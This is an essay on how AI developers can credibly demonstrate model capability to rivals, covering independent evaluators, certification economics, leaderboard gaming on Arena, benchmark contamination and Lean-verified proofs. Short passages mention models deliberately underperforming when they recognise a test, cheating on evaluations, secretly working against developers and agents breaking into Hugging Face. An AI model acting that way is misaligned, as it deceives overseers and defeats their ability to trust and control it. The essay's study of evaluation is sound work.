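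Results should list refusals, service errors and answers from a substitute model separately. Anthropic's API makes refusals easy to identify because it labels them and names the safeguard that caused each one. If a report lists 69 tasks solved, 23 failed and 8 blocked, a customer can estimate how often the product will do the job, and a rival can see that the model might have solved as many as 77 without the blocks.

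## Bringing in an independent evaluator

An outside evaluator can examine evidence that a developer wants to keep from its rivals, then publish only a conclusion. METR did this at Anthropic over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

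Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic had sped up, but not how. They also had to trust METR's conclusion. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

How much a rival learns from such a report depends on how far it trusts the evaluator. Suppose, as before, that the rival thinks a lab is strong with probability 0.3. A good evaluator certifies every strong lab and no weak one, while a bad evaluator, whether careless, misled or bribed, certifies every lab. If the rival is 90% sure that the evaluator is good, a certificate raises its estimate from 0.3 to about 0.81. If it is only 70% sure, the estimate rises to about 0.59. Better tests won't raise it further unless they also give the rival more reason to trust the evaluator.

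The developer also has to trust the evaluator's security, because sharing secrets with the evaluator gives attackers a second place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and probed its infrastructure in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it described both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

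### Which model, for how long, and with what access

An evaluator's result applies to the checkpoint it received. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in testing whether models secretly work against their developers. Testing the final version suits customers, who will use something close to it, but a rival learns little from it about what the developer has in-house.

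Reports also go out of date. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

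Time matters most when an evaluator reports that a model can't do something. Testers who fail to get a model to break into a simulated network in six days might have succeeded in the seventh week, whereas more time wouldn't change the finding if they had succeeded on the second day. Outside assessments have varied widely in length. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months.

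A tester who receives the public version of a model with its safeguards on will get the same refusals as an API customer. Developers have therefore given some evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, versions that refuse less.

The model's private reasoning and the logs of its actions help an evaluator explain a low score. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and one that held back on purpose would get the same score as one that lacked the skill. Logs can also expose cheating, which inflates a score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at OpenAI, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

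### Who pays, who publishes and who can refuse

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to please it. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it has said it does not take funding from AI companies. But companies have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator could lose those benefits after an unwelcome report, even if nobody mentions the connection.

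In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators not be owned by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. They also asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

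The right to block publication can do as much damage as payment. On the earlier test, which strong labs pass 95% of the time and weak labs 10% of the time, a pass on a single attempt raised the rival's estimate to about 0.80. If a lab hires four evaluators, whose mistakes are independent, and can block any of their reports, a weak lab has a 34% chance of at least one pass. A published pass then raises the estimate only to about 0.55, even if all four evaluators are honest.

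Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
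| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as the second level |

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. Reuters reported that earlier in the negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

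Redactions do less harm if the evaluator can tell readers how much they matter. Sato, a member of METR's staff, said that METR had removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report from its 2025 report on GPT-5, and that none of this affected the conclusions. In METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the conclusions relied heavily on material readers couldn't see, and METR was free to say so.

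Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A less obvious restriction is that Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

There is some evidence that evaluators can criticise a developer and keep their access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected, among other things, to a staff survey's small sample and framing. Five months later Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. This example involves one company and one evaluator, and other evaluators may have kept quiet or lost work without anyone hearing of it.

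### Why a certifier might reveal very little

Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) concluded in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that a monopoly certifier interested only in its own income may reveal almost nothing.

Suppose again that labs' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, but that labs can't show evidence themselves and only one certifier can test them. If the certifier charges 25 to publish a lab's exact quality, a lab of quality x that pays is left with x − 25. As in the earlier example of disclosure costs, only labs above 50 pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per lab, the most it can earn by publishing exact quality.

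The certifier can do better by charging 50 and giving every lab that pays the same certificate. If the rival assumes that a lab without a certificate is worthless, even a lab of quality 0 loses nothing by paying, since it pays 50 and is valued at 50. Every lab buys a certificate, the certifier earns 50 per lab, and the rival learns nothing. More generally, Lizzeri found that a monopoly certifier reveals only that quality is above some minimum standard, and that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

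The result assumes that one certifier sets its own fee, chooses what to publish, tests accurately and wants only profit. Few of these assumptions fit AI evaluation:

- METR, Apollo, SecureBio and others can all do similar work, although each specialises. METR lives largely on donations.
- Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tests public models without needing anyone's permission, but it has also built tests for paying clients.
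- UK AISI is a government body and needs no fees. It does need developers to cooperate before it can test a model that the public can't use, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

In AI, the developer usually has more power than the certifier, because it chooses the evaluator and controls access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic". Certificates may still be vague, but here it is because vagueness suits the developer. If every leading company can announce that "an independent evaluator has reviewed our model", the announcement is about as uninformative as Lizzeri's certificate, and readers need to know what the evaluator found.

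Roland Strausz (2005), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asked when a certifier would refuse a bribe. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of $1 million a year from honest work, and values each year's income at 90% of the year before. Its future profits are then worth

$1 million × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $9 million.

If taking a bribe would end an evaluator's business, it is better off financially refusing any bribe below $9 million and accepting any above. Higher fees and more clients give it more to lose. Strausz concluded that honest certification needs high prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would otherwise charge, and that it tends towards a single certifier. Competition may make certificates more informative, as in Lizzeri's result, but it may also make certifiers cheaper to bribe.

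By this reasoning, an AI evaluator's income could never be enough to keep it honest, since even a 1% rise in OpenAI's valuation would be worth billions of dollars to its owners. Its honesty has to rest on other things, such as fraud law, staff who would resign or leak, and donors who would leave. An evaluator is also less likely to take an outright bribe than to become gradually dependent on a company's access, contracts and goodwill.

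Strausz's certifier fears punishment because buyers eventually find out whether the product was good. That threat, like a developer's concern for its reputation, is weakest when the developer never releases the model.

### The FrontierMath case

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's independence involved Epoch AI. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored about 25%.

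Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

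When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on FrontierMath and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. Epoch thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own set had 290. The margins of error would then be about 6 points for OpenAI's score and 3.5 for Epoch's, too small for luck to explain the gap. OpenAI may also have used a stronger harness or more computing time. Its staff said that they had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use, and ARC Prize confirmed that it was a different model from the one it had tested in December. Most people remembered the 25%, although OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score for o3 with less computing, close to what Epoch found.

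None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the only assurance sceptics had that it didn't was a verbal agreement between OpenAI and Epoch. The 50 held-back problems gave Epoch a better check, since a model that had memorised solutions should score much lower on those than on the rest. But with only 50 problems, the margin of error on a 25% score is about 12 points, so only heavy memorisation would show up clearly.

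The case also shows how a third party's name can lend credibility to a result the third party didn't produce. Epoch wrote the test, but OpenAI ran it in December, using a model and harness that Epoch hadn't examined.

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies much as accountants examine their finances. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, such as training processes, the insides of models and records of decisions. They would then publish their conclusions and share a full report with the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

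Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much an auditor takes on trust.

- AAL-1 is the best of what evaluators already did when the proposal appeared. They rely heavily on the company's information and can mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
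- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less for granted. At AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

For most rivals and governments, the important gap is between AAL-2 and AAL-4. An auditor at AAL-2 can catch a company's mistakes and many exaggerations, but a company determined to hide its best model might still succeed. A government that suspects a foreign developer of deliberate deception would therefore get limited reassurance from any audit possible today.

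The proposal also addresses the incentives that worried Strausz. It calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. It recommends an official body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Several of its authors work at evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which could gain work from such a system but would also be subject to its rules.

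Its scope is safety and security. Auditors would verify claims about misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and social harms such as addiction. They would need to do some capability testing, because an unreliable model counts as a risk, but they would not check whether a company's model is better than its competitor's.

### Pledges and laws in 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, such as details of its computing power and training.

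On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators will receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will examine claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors would detect any attempt to do so.

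Also in September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntarily pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors. It is aimed at their conduct, and being on the register doesn't show that an auditor can measure a model's ability well.

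| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Does it cover capability? |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Safety and security claims and practices | Only where ability affects risk |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Partly: METR measured how fast capabilities were advancing |
| OpenAI's first agreements | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use | Very little |
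| White House accord | Safety practices | No: the companies monitor capabilities themselves |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with safety-framework rules | No |
| California AB 1405 | The auditors | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Models, through evaluations by qualified outsiders | Yes, for abilities that could cause serious harm |

A developer could satisfy nearly all of these and still publish an inflated benchmark score. A rival that reads "independently audited" beside a capability claim should check whether the auditor examined that claim.

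### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. An evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and a company badge and still have nothing to report that outsiders can assess. To produce evidence, the evaluator needs a falsifiable claim, a method for testing it, and permission to publish the results.

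Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies make standardised claims that an auditor could verify about the risk of losing control of AI, or that researchers have a settled way to measure that risk. She worries that talk of auditing is premature, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on experts' opaque judgment. Six weeks later, a report on Anthropic by METR, where Cotra works, had to rely on such judgment.

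Capability claims are easier to audit than claims about control, because a test score already has a definition. An evaluator can rerun the test, state the settings and publish the result without disclosing how the developer trained the model. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure evaluations are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to solve Cotra's problem by taking the developer's own safety claims and setting out to verify or falsify each one. The same method would suit capability claims. A developer could give an evaluator the claim it plans to announce, specifying the checkpoint, harness and budget, and the evaluator could publish whether it held up.

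### Questions to ask of an outside report

1. Did the evaluator run the test itself, or did it only write the test or review the developer's results?
2. Which checkpoint did it test, on what date, and is that the version on sale or the one in the announcement?
3. How many people worked on it, for how long, and did they run out of time?
4. Were the safeguards on, and what happened to refused requests?
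5. Could the evaluator read the model's reasoning and the full logs, and did it check for cheating or deliberate underperformance?
6. Had the developer seen the questions or answers, and did the evaluator hold any back?
7. Who paid, in money, free tokens or future work, and when did the evaluator disclose it?
8. Could the developer block the report, and did it commission others that it hasn't published?
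9. What did the developer redact, and do the conclusions depend on it?
10. Does the report address the capability claim, or only the company's safety practices?

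## Using public leaderboards as proof

A developer can also point to a public leaderboard, where another organisation ranks many companies' models under common rules. The developer gives up little secrecy, and rivals get a comparison that the developer didn't calculate. Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public votes. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI each combine the results of many tests into one index. ARC Prize tests models on questions it keeps hidden.

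### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then calculates the ratings that best account for all the votes. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400)).

Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of votes, a lead of 100 points 64%, and a lead of 400 points 91%.

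This method, called the Bradley–Terry model, accounts for opponents' strength, so an AI model gains more by beating strong models than weak ones. It also predicts results for pairs that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C.

Luck affects every rating. For a model facing equally good opponents, the standard error after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points and the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way. At 10,000 votes, the margin is about 7 points.

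### Submitting many versions and publishing one

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results privately. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants whose ratings differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about what 1,200 votes each would give. On average, the top variant's rating will be about 20 points too high, compared with 15 points if the company tests ten variants and 6 if it tests two. If the company releases the top scorer of the 27, its rating will correspond to winning 53% of votes against the other variants, although it would really win half.

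For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of two million Arena votes and sampled live votes from January to March 2025. They found ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, all 27 in the month before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. They found none from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test variants privately. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, which makes competing models.

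"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that two identical copies of a Cohere model entered in Chatbot Arena scored 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but a company that can see both scores and publish the higher one benefits from that error. Arena also rejected the paper's simulations, in which private testing raised scores by 50 points or more, because the researchers had chosen how much the simulated variants differed. The objection is fair, and the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, reporting about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

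Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple noise calculation gives about 14, so Arena's figure is plausible. Arena added that the gain fades as new people vote. In the example above, luck added 20 points to a score based on 1,200 votes. After release, 1,200 new votes would cut the excess to about 10 points, and 10,800 new votes would cut it to about 2. The inflation is therefore largest at launch, when the company is most likely to advertise its rank.

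If the variants really do differ, Arena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model, but Singh and colleagues worry that developers learn to please Arena's voters without making better models. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react. The experiment still gives some reason to think that training on Arena's data improves a model's results on Arena more than its general skill.

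Developers have had unequal access to Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models left out models such as Llama, and gave 40.9% as the correct share. The paper's 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

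### What Arena changed

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere had tested more models than OpenAI or xAI. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* shows that it has since adopted some of the critics' proposals.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's rule now |
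|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private variants' | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters at fair rates | Usually equal rates, with adjustments that Arena corrects for in the ratings |
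| List every retired model | A public list |

The most useful change for a rival is the "preliminary" label. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has applied this label to any score that includes votes from before a model's release, until enough people have voted on the public version. The label doesn't show how many variants the developer tried, so a reader can't calculate how inflated the score is likely to be.

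Since 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users with abnormal voting patterns and votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its name. These filters matter because *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed that an attacker could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model wrote an answer, then vote accordingly. In an offline simulation without such defences, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

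### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which the blogger Willison reproduced, credited Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different version for download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

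Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. Arena's "style control" setting, which corrects for length and formatting, lowered it from second to fifth. Luck in picking from 27 variants probably can't explain a fall of 30 places, since the 38-point gap in Singh's experiment spanned only nine models. Meta had tuned the experimental version to appeal to voters.

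Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta hadn't told readers that the score didn't apply to the free download.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He called it "simply not true" and blamed uneven quality on companies that were still setting the models up. Even if his denial is true, it doesn't explain the customised version.

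Yann LeCun went further in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta, telling the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, but he was also in open dispute with the company and had said he'd had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama. His account fits the Arena episode but doesn't establish that Meta did the same on other tests.

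The affair did have consequences for Meta. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. Fortune (2026) still mentioned the accusations when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 fifteen months later.

For early releases, Arena now requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, so a mismatch like Maverick's would break an explicit rule. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

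### Indexes that combine many tests

Maverick's 32nd place didn't mean it was a poor model, since Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The index combines scores from tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself, so a model can't raise its score by using emoticons, but the company decides how much each test counts.

Suppose model X scores 90 on coding and 50 on mathematics, and model Y scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, X leads 70 to 65. If coding counts for a quarter of the total, Y leads 67.5 to 60. Both rankings correctly summarize the same results, so a company can truthfully advertise whichever one suits it.

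A change in marking rules can also change a model's score when the model itself has not changed. Shortly after the Llama 4 launch, Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 points to 43, while Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. In October 2026, Arena corrected a score for how reliably models use a computer's command line. The old score measured how quickly a model recovered from errors, so a model that made none got no credit. Many models changed rank after the correction.

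The Epoch Capabilities Index works more like Arena's ratings, with tests in place of opponents. Epoch uses a large table of results to estimate how able each model is and how hard each test is, so it can compare models that took different tests. A model that does well on a hard test gains more than one that does equally well on an easy test. But if a model has memorised the answers to a hard test, its score will overstate its ability.

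### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, its 2024 set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, it reported faulty marking as well as contamination. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82.

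Most of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct work. In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests checked fixes for three. If all 82 flawed tasks required inside knowledge to pass, a perfect programmer without it would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was almost no room for honest improvement.

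The bugs and their fixes are public, so models could have known the answers beforehand. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini recalled the corrected code and its line numbers from a task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned an option required by the hidden tests, which it remembered from a later version of the software.

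Contamination and faulty tests therefore make each other worse. A model that has memorised the fix passes an unfair test, which a model new to the task fails, so a higher score may be evidence of exposure to the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a human making the final decision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

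Some of Pro's tests are too weak to catch incomplete fixes, which inflates scores. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, memory or good guesses. OpenAI's reviews don't show how much each contributes.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings but not the list of tasks it judged broken, so outsiders can't recalculate any company's score on the sound tasks. He also notes that, in its launch table for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported the model's Pro score despite attaching a warning about memorisation, and placed it next to a score on an internal test that outsiders can't examine. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its tests' unstated requirements and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

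### What hidden questions protect

An evaluator can prevent much of this by keeping its questions secret. Developers then can't train on them, whether deliberately or by accident, as probably happened with SWE-bench. Secrecy also stops outsiders from looking for faulty questions. OpenAI found SWE-bench's flaws because it could read the tasks and run their tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process. Some developers may still know a secret test's contents, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath, which it had paid for.

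Testing a closed model makes secret test questions less secret, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's computers. That is why ARC Prize calls the unpublished set it uses for such tests "Semi-Private". The developer doesn't receive the answers, but it could save the questions, have people solve them and train its next model on the results. An evaluator can ask the developer to promise to delete the questions, but it can't easily check that the developer has deleted them.

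Singh and colleagues point out that a company that serves its own model can collect every prompt Arena sends it, while a developer whose model runs on another company's machines can usually request only 20% of the data involving its model. Arena also gives developers the conversations from tests of unreleased models.

| Questions | Can the developer train on them? | Can outsiders look for faults? |
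|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden, sent through the developer's API | Yes, if it saves the prompts | No |
| Hidden, run on the evaluator's own machines | No, unless they leak | No |
| Written after the model's release | Not for that model | Yes, once published |

An evaluator normally needs a model's weights to run hidden questions on its own machines, so testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer. The safest set for a closed model is one the evaluator has never sent to that developer. A set gives weaker protection each time the evaluator reuses it on that developer's models.

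Comparing public and hidden scores can reveal memorisation, but a gap between them can have other causes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than on the Semi-Private ones, which could mean that it had seen material about the public games or that the Semi-Private games are harder. If other developers' models show a similar drop, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

### What a rival can infer from a rank

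The size of a lead on a leaderboard is better evidence than the rank. Suppose a company announces on launch day that its model is first on Arena, 15 points ahead of a rival's, which means it would win about 52% of votes between the two. If the company picked the best of 27 equally good variants with 1,200 votes each, luck alone would give it a lead of about 20 points over an equal competitor, so the announcement is hardly evidence that its model is better. A 100-point lead would be far too large for this kind of luck, but it could still come from a style that voters like. The rival can check for this by turning on style control.

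A high Arena rating also shows only that voters prefer a model's answers. Voters can judge whether an explanation is clear, but many can't tell whether a long proof or a medical answer is right. Arena has tried to address this with a separate ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts and, since June 2026, another that tracks how models behave on real jobs, including how often users have to correct them. These rankings are more relevant to a rival who wants to know how skilled a model is at real work.

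Ranking high on several different kinds of leaderboard is better evidence of capability than ranking first on one. Tuning a model to please voters won't help it solve ARC Prize's puzzles, and memorising old bug fixes won't make its letters more pleasant to read. A model near the top of all three kinds is therefore probably strong, while a lead on only one is a reason to look more closely at how that leaderboard works. For ARC-AGI-3, the rival should also check that both scores come from the same harness.

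A low rank is weaker evidence about the company than about the model. Arena's public leaderboard lists only models that people can use or soon will be able to, and Arena removes unreleased models after testing them. A company in tenth place may have a much better model that it has already tested on Arena, and only the company and Arena would know its score.

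## Publishing results that anyone can check while the model stays private

To appear on a leaderboard, a developer has to let somebody else send questions to its model. It can avoid this by publishing something the model made, which works as evidence of capability when the product is hard to make but easy to check. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

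A correct proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades is much stronger evidence of this kind, but it doesn't show how often the model fails, how much the proof cost or how much people helped.

### What Lean certifies

A Lean file contains the theorem and the steps of its proof, written in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms (assumptions that Lean takes as given) and results it has already checked. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Anyone can download the file and run the check without trusting the company or understanding the argument.

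noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, lists three things the kernel doesn't cover. An author can add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the theorem. An author can also write "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a missing step for the time being. Readers can detect both by searching the code and having Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. Quartz (2026) reported that ten proofs OpenAI released in August contained no "sorry" at all.

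The third gap, which the Yang–Mills committee had to close, is that a person must judge whether the formal theorem means the same as the announced one. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no two positive cubes add up to another cube. If the Lean version left out "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample, and Lean would correctly accept a disproof of the formal statement even though Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

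### When the paper and the code differ

Companies usually publish a Lean file beside a paper in ordinary mathematical prose, and readers tend to assume that a valid file means the paper's proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed with a small example why this assumption may be wrong. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the code ran might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

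Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds on the fluid's pressure and different arguments for them. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

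They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which is also unsolvable. This only rules out a program that works on every text, so a mathematician can still compare one formal theorem with one announcement.

These mismatches hardly matter to a rival judging OpenAI's ability, because the Lean proof is enough to show that OpenAI had a proof, but they do matter to mathematicians who want to use the paper's lemmas. The difference between the two audiences is greater for the Yang–Mills result, because the committee published about a million lines of Lean code but held back the written proof, according to Mint.

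### Where the Navier–Stokes claim stands

OpenAI's theorem is that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth external force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, allows such a force in its official description, so the proof settles the problem as written. Scientific American reported that many experts imagine the problem without the force and that it is unclear whether the method could work without one, so it is disputable whether OpenAI solved the problem they had in mind. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

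Mathematicians NPR contacted for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

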